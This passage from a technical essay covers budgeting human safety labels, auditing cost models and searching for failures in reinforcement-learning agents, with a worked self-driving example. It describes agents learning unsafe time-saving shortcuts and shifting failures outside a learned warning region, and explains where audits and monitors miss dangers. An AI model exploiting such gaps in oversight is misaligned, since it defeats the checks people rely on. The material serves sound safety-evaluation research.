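| 1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 5 |

If the standard is success in four out of five runs, novelty sampling needs 500 labels, 75% fewer than the 2,000 that random selection needs. A real test would need more than five runs per cell, since one lucky run could double or halve the estimate.

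*SENIOR* (2025) comes close to this design for robot tasks learned from comparisons. It tested several methods with 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels on locking a door and opening a window. On the door, SENIOR succeeded nearly every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least four times as many (1,000 or more). Some of that difference may come from SENIOR's changes to how the robot explores rather than from selection. The goal was task success, not safety.

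Human labelers add another difficulty because they may get better with practice or favor one method. *RIME* handled this well by training two methods at the same time and shuffling their clips, so the labelers didn't know which method produced each clip. Kazantzidis and colleagues report the burden on people and the computing time alongside reward and safety, which would be good practice across the field.

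### When to use the labels

The uniform and decreasing schedules that Chirra and colleagues tested divide a budget very differently. With $B$ labels and $R$ rounds, the decreasing one gives round $t$

$$n_t=\frac{B}{t\,H_R},\qquad H_R=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1R .$$

For 500 labels and 20 rounds, $H_{20}\approx 3.6$, so the first round gets 139 labels, the last gets 7, and the first three together use about half the budget.

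The decreasing schedule may have done better in their tests because an early mistake in the cost model affects everything the agent learns afterward. The drawback is that few labels are left for dangers that appear late. Suppose the driving agent starts to make bad merges in round 11, in 1% of its drives, and each round's labels go to random drives:

| Schedule | Labels in round 1 | Labels left after round 10 | Chance of missing every bad merge |
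|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25 | 250 | 8% |
| Proportional to $1/t$ | 139 | 93 | 39% |
| 90% before training, the rest spread evenly | 2 or 3 | 25 | 78% |

RLSF's falling query rate can avoid this problem because it rises again if merging creates unfamiliar states in round 11. However, this makes the total number of labels hard to predict. On Point Circle the standard error was 185 trajectories over six runs, so a single run would typically differ from the average of 890 by about 450. The total also depends heavily on the setup. When Low and colleagues reran RLSF on Walker2d under different conditions, it used 15,227 labeled trajectories, compared with 4,170 in the original experiments. A team with a fixed budget could cap the queries in each round and carry unused ones forward, to leave some for unfamiliar states that appear late.

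#### Most labels before training

The last schedule in the table has the same proportions as PbCRL's, which used 18,000 queries before policy training and 2,000 during it. The main advantage of this schedule is that people can label stored trajectories in parallel, at any time, without delaying the agent.

If each PbCRL query covers a pair of trajectories and takes a minute, labeling the stored data would take 300 hours and labeling the fresh data 33. A minute is enough to watch two 20-second videos and make three judgments. Policy training took only about 3.5 hours on the researchers' computer, so even the fresh labels would require about ten people working at once, or training would have to pause for labels.

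Fresh labels seem worthwhile. On Push, where the cost limit was 35, the average true cost was 37.5 with only stored data and 34.9 with both stored and fresh data. Cost fell similarly on the Goal task. Reward on Push also fell, from 3.8 to 3.2. The Push costs varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance. If the version with only stored data had just 18,000 labels, some of the improvement could also have come from having more labels rather than fresher ones.

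PbCRL also uses each new batch to adjust the cost model until the share of trajectories the model predicts to be unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe. This works best if the batch is typical of the agent's behavior. If a selection rule filled the batch with unusual trajectories, PbCRL would adjust the model to fit those.

#### Querying when progress stalls

Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking for help only when learning gets stuck. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress such as reward or distance to the goal. It queries a human when progress has clearly reversed or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits for a while before it can query again, and stops querying when the budget runs out. The human answers each query with the right action for one state, rather than a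 safety label.

They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube:

| Rule | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ halved the number of queries compared with always asking, but random querying used slightly fewer still. Muraleedharan and J H suggest the task was too easy for timing to matter, and report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random querying.

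Even on a harder task, SPARQ's rule would be a poor way to schedule safety labels. An agent that discovers a dangerous shortcut makes good progress, so the rule would not request labels. If the driving agent's bad merges save time, for example, its measured progress would improve just when a person should be watching. The progress measure could include true safety, but measuring that would require the labels the rule is meant to save.

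### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

The budget's size can also affect which selection rule works best. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that small budgets should go to typical examples and large ones to unusual or uncertain examples. They model the data as two regions, one easier to learn than the other.

Suppose 80% of driving is ordinary following and 20% is merging, and that the model needs ten times as many labels to make the same progress on merging. With their example of an error that shrinks exponentially, the average error after $m_1$ labels on following and $m_2$ on merging is

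$$E=0.8\,e^{-m_1}+0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}.$$

We can count $m_1$ and $m_2$ in hundreds of labels. Random selection divides a total of $m$ into $m_1=0.8m$ and $m_2=0.2m$. Moving a few labels from merging to following reduces the error as long as following has the larger marginal benefit:

$$0.8\,e^{-0.8m}>0.02\,e^{-0.02m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m<\frac{\ln 40}{0.78}\approx 4.7 .$$

With fewer than about 470 labels, following should get more than its share, because the model learns a lot about a common situation from each label. Beyond 470, the model has mostly learned following, so the extra labels should go to merging. Hacohen and colleagues prove a general version of this test and give conditions under which the preference switches only once.

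The formula counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for safety. If a mistake about merging is $w$ times as bad as one about following, the switch comes at

$$m=\frac{\ln(40/w)}{0.78}.$$

For $w=10$ that is about 180 labels, and for $w$ of 40 or more, merging should get extra labels from the start. A team can apply this only to a danger it already knows about, because it can't assign a weight to a kind of bad merge that nobody has seen.

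Another reason to avoid uncertainty sampling at first is that neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly when they have few labels. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) notes that many uncertainty rules may then fail to beat random selection. Hacohen and colleagues' alternative, TypiClust, chooses examples without using any labels. It divides the data into as many clusters as there are labels to collect and picks the example in the densest part of each cluster. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A model trained on ten labeled images chosen this way, along with unlabeled images, reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

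A rule like this would give a driving team a quick overview of common behavior. It would be a poor way to find 20 bad merges in 10,000 drives, because drives with bad merges would almost never be the most typical in their cluster.

It is also hard to know whether a budget is small. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) points out that this depends on the data and the model, and offers a rule that shifts gradually from representative examples to uncertain ones. The rule beat the other methods tested on several image datasets, at both low and high budgets. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) instead compares simple versions of both approaches with random selection and uses the results to choose a strategy. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which spreading queries widely often works best.

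Unlike an image dataset, an agent in training keeps changing while labels accumulate. A driving team with 5,000 labels on following distance has a large budget for that skill but may have no labels on merging. The cost model's uncertainty is then worth using for following distance but means very little for merging. When the agent starts to merge, it would make sense to label some typical merges first, then those for which the model's classification is uncertain.

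## Testing for dangerous regions that were never labeled

A team can use its whole label budget sensibly and still leave a dangerous region unlabeled. Disagreement sampling skips a bad merge that every cost model rates as safe, and novelty sampling can skip one whose codes match those of harmless merges. If the simulated traffic is light, the agent may also never merge in training but then have to merge in deployment when roadworks close its lane.

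A random sample of the agent's current drives can expose bad merges that the selection rule skipped, but not merges that the agent never made. Finding those requires drives recorded under deployment conditions or a search in a simulator.

### The feedback loop in RLSF

If the cost model overestimates the cost of a region, the agent can end up avoiding it and so make fewer of the visits that would correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues proposed this feedback loop to explain why RLSF's policy became overly cautious in an experiment that kept only about the last two rounds of feedback. They think this also happened partly because the cost model forgot older labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

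Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a similar pattern in people and organizations the hot stove effect. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner also ends up with biased estimates if it tries a badly rated option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

Overestimating cost can make the agent unsafe as well as too careful. Suppose the cost model gives every merge the same high cost. When roadworks force the agent to merge, the predicted cost will be the same for a large gap as for a small one, so the agent will take whichever is faster.

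Chirra and colleagues say that underestimates should correct themselves, but that happens only if a labeler sees the agent's mistakes. If people label a random 5% of drives, they have a better than even chance of seeing a particular mistake by the 14th time the agent makes it, and a 95% chance by the 59th. When a mistake saves time, training leads the agent to make it more often, so labelers tend to see it sooner.

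Repetition doesn't help in the same way under RLSF. Suppose the labeler has already seen a safe merge with the same codes as the bad ones. Even if bad merges rose from 20 in 10,000 drives to 2,000, none of them would count as novel, and the labeler would see one only in a drive that was novel for some other reason. The argument therefore works only for dangers with new codes.

One fix that takes little work is to label a few random drives in every round. Once 20% of drives contain a bad merge, five randomly chosen drives have a 67% chance of including at least one that does.

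### How to audit a cost model

An audit estimates how often the finished cost model is wrong when it predicts that behavior is safe. The procedure is simple:

1. Fix the cost model and the policy, so that neither changes during the audit.
2. Run the policy under conditions like those in deployment, and classify every trajectory with the cost model.
3. Draw trajectories at random from those the model predicts to be safe.
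4. Ask people to label them without showing them the prediction.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the false-safe rate, which here means the share of predicted-safe trajectories that are unsafe.

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random trajectories include no unsafe one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound after a clean audit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

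A clean audit of 300 trajectories gives a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Finding an unsafe trajectory doesn't ruin the calculation, but it raises the bound:

| Unsafe trajectories found | Bound with 300 audited | Bound with 3,000 audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

An audit of 300 trajectories that finds none unsafe can rule out a common danger but not a rare one. Suppose the driving team audits the cost model that recognizes all 180 cases of tailgating but predicts that all 20 bad merges are safe. It predicts that 9,820 of the 10,000 trajectories are safe, so its false-safe rate is 0.2%. An audit of 300 of these has a 54% chance of including no bad merge. The team would then bound the false-safe rate at 1%, which is correct but would allow for nearly 100 unsafe drives among the 9,820.

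Whether a tighter bound is practical depends on how long each example takes to label. Labeling 3,000 drives at 15 seconds each takes 12.5 hours, while labeling 3,000 agent transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours. For very rare accidents, random testing becomes impractical even without human labels. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would need at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, and about 300 million without an accident to be 95% confident.

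The bound also assumes that labelers recognize every unsafe trajectory. If they catch only half, a clean audit of 300 trajectories supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%. A team also shouldn't keep auditing new versions of a model until one passes. If every version has a false-safe rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of a clean audit, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

### Why the training labels don't work as an audit

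It is tempting to estimate the error rate from the labels already collected, but a selection rule chooses unusual cases. Suppose 500 labels come mostly from drives on which the cost model is uncertain:

| Group | Drives | True error rate | Labels | Expected errors found | Drives represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertain | 1,000 | 20% | 400 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Model confident | 9,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 | 90 |

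About 16% of the labels reveal an error, but the true error rate over all 10,000 drives is 2.2%. Importance weighting corrects this overestimate by counting each label in proportion to the number of drives it represents. The weighted estimate is then, on average, $(80\times2.5+0.2\times90)/10{,}000=2.2\%$.

A single estimate can still be misleading. There is an 82% chance that the 100 labels on confident predictions include no error, in which case the estimate leaves out confident mistakes. If they include one error, it adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate.

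Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the more complicated case in which the selection probabilities change after every label. With $N$ candidates and $M$ labels, the weight of the $m$-th label is

$$w_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule selected that candidate at that step, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is what that probability would be under random selection. If the two are equal, the weight is 1. A candidate that the rule was unlikely to pick gets a larger weight. The estimated error is the average of the weighted errors.

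The weights remove the bias only if every candidate has some chance of being selected. If a rule would never pick the 20 bad merges, the estimate is too low by the amount they contribute, 0.2 percentage points. Novelty sampling and the usual forms of disagreement sampling have this problem because they always take the highest-scoring candidates. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing candidates at random some of the time and following the rule otherwise.

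That makes the estimate valid, but not all the labels are useful for the audit. If a tenth of 500 selections from 10,000 drives are random, those 50 labels have weights of about 10, while the ones the rule chose have weights of 0.05 or less. The result is roughly as informative as a random audit of 50 drives, which gives a bound of about 6% even if it finds nothing dangerous.

The cost model was trained on these labels, so it probably predicts them better than it predicts new cases. No weighting can remove this additional bias. Farquhar and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model doesn't depend on the labels used to test it, so an audit needs fresh labels.

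### Choosing audit labels actively

Importance weights are more useful when a team chooses new cases to label specifically for testing. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the fixed model will be wrong. It samples those cases more often and uses the weights above to correct for the oversampling. On simpler image datasets, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to estimate the model's error with the same precision, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

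The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the model being tested. In one experiment, choosing images by the tested network's own entropy gave worse estimates than random selection. A network can have very low entropy on an image it gets badly wrong, and the rule then almost never picks that image. A separate ensemble identified most of these confident mistakes. For the driving agent, an ensemble trained on the same labels could make the same mistakes about merges. Kossen and colleagues also give every candidate a minimum chance of selection, which limits how large a weight can get.

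Results for language models are mixed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the estimation error in text classification by 32% on average, compared with random selection. But its method for judging the accuracy of a single test was too optimistic. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time, which would be a serious problem for a safety claim. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that importance weighting did no better than random selection when models wrote out their answers. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions on which the tested model was unsure, so it selected few of these questions, and those few had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

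### Stratified audits

Liu and colleagues instead used a stratified test, which divides the candidates into groups and samples at random from each. The overall estimate weights each group by its size and is unbiased for any grouping, as long as every group gets at least one label. A poor surrogate can therefore waste labels but can't bias the estimate. On language and image benchmarks, the test reduced the labels needed by 22.9% on average.

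Their rule for dividing the labels is fairly cautious. Each group gets a number in proportion to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ is the surrogate's average agreement with itself over repeated answers. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per candidate as another. This suits a safety audit, since a group that looks easy may contain the confident mistakes.

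A driving team could audit drives with merges as a separate group. Suppose 400 of the 9,820 predicted-safe drives contain a merge, including the 20 bad ones. If 60 of the 300 audit labels go to these 400 drives, the chance of missing every bad merge falls from 54% to about 4%. The bound on the overall false-safe rate becomes slightly looser, at 1.2% instead of 1.0% if all 300 labels come back safe.

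Allocating labels by group helps only if the groups separate dangerous behavior from other behavior. If the danger is in merging, a team that suspects this can group the merges together and check them thoroughly, but would gain almost nothing from grouping drives by weather. Nobody knows in advance which grouping will matter, so it makes sense to spread most of the labels across groups in proportion to their size.

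### Searching for failures

Another approach is to look for situations where the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they train the network on data from earlier versions, which failed more often. They then draw a batch of random starting conditions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent fails.

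The same network can help estimate how often the agent fails. The tests run each starting condition in proportion to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the condition normally occurs and $f(x)$ is its predicted probability of failure. Compared with its normal frequency, a condition that is 100 times as risky comes up ten times as often. Importance weights then correct for this. The table shows how many runs each method needed:

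| Task | Runs to find a failure, random | Runs to find a failure, guided | Runs to estimate the rate, random | Runs to estimate the rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The last two columns show the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The simulator automatically detected every failure, as either a fall or a collision with a wall. For dangers that only a person can recognize, someone would have to watch each run, which is realistic for 33 runs but not for 110,000.

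These savings depend on earlier agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. That assumption is reasonable for a humanoid that sometimes loses its balance, but it might not hold for a driving agent that learns late in training to save time with bad merges. Earlier versions rarely merged, so the network would have few examples of merging and might predict little risk there. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that when the network underestimates the risk of some conditions, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the total number of runs.

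In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in the planning software of a commercial truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the formula above the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, and diffusion-based failure sampling caused them in nine of 300.

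Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than the diffusion method, but it wasn't clearly better. It tended to repeat one pattern of failure and relied on sensor errors that were much less likely. The diffusion method found collisions that were more varied and more likely to occur in practice. The number of failures a search finds is therefore a poor measure of how often the truck would crash or how many kinds of crash are possible.

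A random audit can put an upper bound on how common dangers are. A failure search can prove that a danger exists, but finding none doesn't by itself establish such a bound, because the search may have looked in the wrong places. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners already use similar searches but struggle when scenarios involve many variables. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models, estimating how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare harmful output.

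### A warning system with a guaranteed miss rate

Even after these tests, some dangers may remain, so it is useful to have a warning when the agent gets close to one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built such a system for small drones. A person watches the robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at which each of those $N$ runs stopped, then works as follows:

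1. For each stored state, it finds the distance to the nearest other stored state.
2. It sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as the warning radius, where $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed miss rate.
3. During operation, it gives a warning whenever the robot comes within that radius of a stored state.

With 25 unsafe runs and an allowed miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 21. On average over different sets of recorded runs, the system then misses at most 20% of the runs that become unsafe. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, though a poor one causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also using the distance to states from safe runs.

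The method requires few labels compared with the earlier experiments. In one simulation, the original controller crashed in 52% of runs, so collecting 25 unsafe runs would take about 50 runs in total. In a test with human labels, one author watched 200 simulated flights toward a gate and stopped 45 of them. The average miss rate stayed within the allowed limit.

Safer agents need more labels, because only unsafe runs count toward $N$. The allowed miss rate can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8% for 25 unsafe runs. A 1% miss rate requires 99 unsafe runs. The driving agent is unsafe in 2% of its drives, so finding 99 unsafe ones would mean labeling about 5,000 randomly chosen drives.

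The guarantee also requires the stored unsafe states and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy this. Feldman and colleagues used a room with obstacles in both halves to test what happens when conditions change. When every recorded run started in one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test runs started in the other. When a quarter of the recorded runs started in the other half, the miss rate stayed close to the allowed 5% however the test runs were divided between the halves.

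A system that satisfies the guarantee can still miss an entire kind of danger. Bad merges make up 20 of the driving agent's 200 unsafe trajectories. A system that caught every case of tailgating but no bad merges would have a miss rate of 10%, which may be the rate the team asked for.

Training an agent to avoid the warning region can also shift its failures outside that region. When Feldman and colleagues constrained their drone controller in this way, its collision rate fell from 52% to 32%, but the remaining collisions clustered near the corners of obstacles, outside the region. Their alternative intervened only when it predicted that the drone would enter the region, then steered it toward a recorded safe flight, which reduced the collision rate to 14%. Training a policy on a cost model can similarly shift its mistakes toward behavior that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, so an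 audit of an earlier policy doesn't provide a bound for the current one.

### Dividing 500 labels

Here is one way for the driving team to divide its budget, assuming 20 rounds of training:

| Use | Labels | When | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty sampling | 140 | Seven per round | Leaves labels for behavior that appears late |
| Disagreement sampling | 60 | Later rounds | Covers two safety boundaries at 30 labels each |
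| Random audit | 300 | After training | Gives a bound of about 1% if every label is safe |

The audit gets the largest share because a smaller one would provide little assurance. With 150 labels, the bound after a clean audit would be 2%. Using all 500 would reduce it only to 0.6%, and would take 200 labels from training, where they can do more good.

Novelty sampling comes next because it can find a kind of danger nobody has labeled. The cap of seven per round prevents early swerves and crashes from using up the labeling budget. If a round has fewer than seven novel drives, the remaining labels can go to random ones, which also helps correct underestimated costs that RLSF would leave uncorrected.

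Disagreement sampling gets the fewest labels and starts later, because several cost models are unlikely to disagree usefully about bad merges until at least one has trained on an example. It gets 60 labels, 30 each for the following distance and the gap needed for a merge, based on the earlier bisection example. Real boundaries depend on more than one measurement, so 60 labels would locate them only roughly. But a slightly wrong following distance is usually less dangerous than an unknown kind of accident.

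Labeling 500 random drives instead would miss all 20 bad merges 36% of the time. The plan's audit alone would miss them 54% of the time if those merges are equally common in the audited drives. The plan is therefore more likely than random labeling to find a bad merge if novelty sampling has at least a one-in-three chance of finding one during training. That seems achievable if the hash cells separate bad merges from safe ones. If the cells are too large, the chance could be as low as 5%, and random labeling would be better.

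If the audit finds a bad merge, the team can add it to the training data, but the retrained model and policy will need a new audit. So it is better to label the 300 in two halves. If the first 150 are all safe, the team labels the rest and can still reach the 1% bound. If any are unsafe, the team stops, retrains, and uses the other 150 labels on fresh drives from the new policy. If those are all safe, the bound is 2%.
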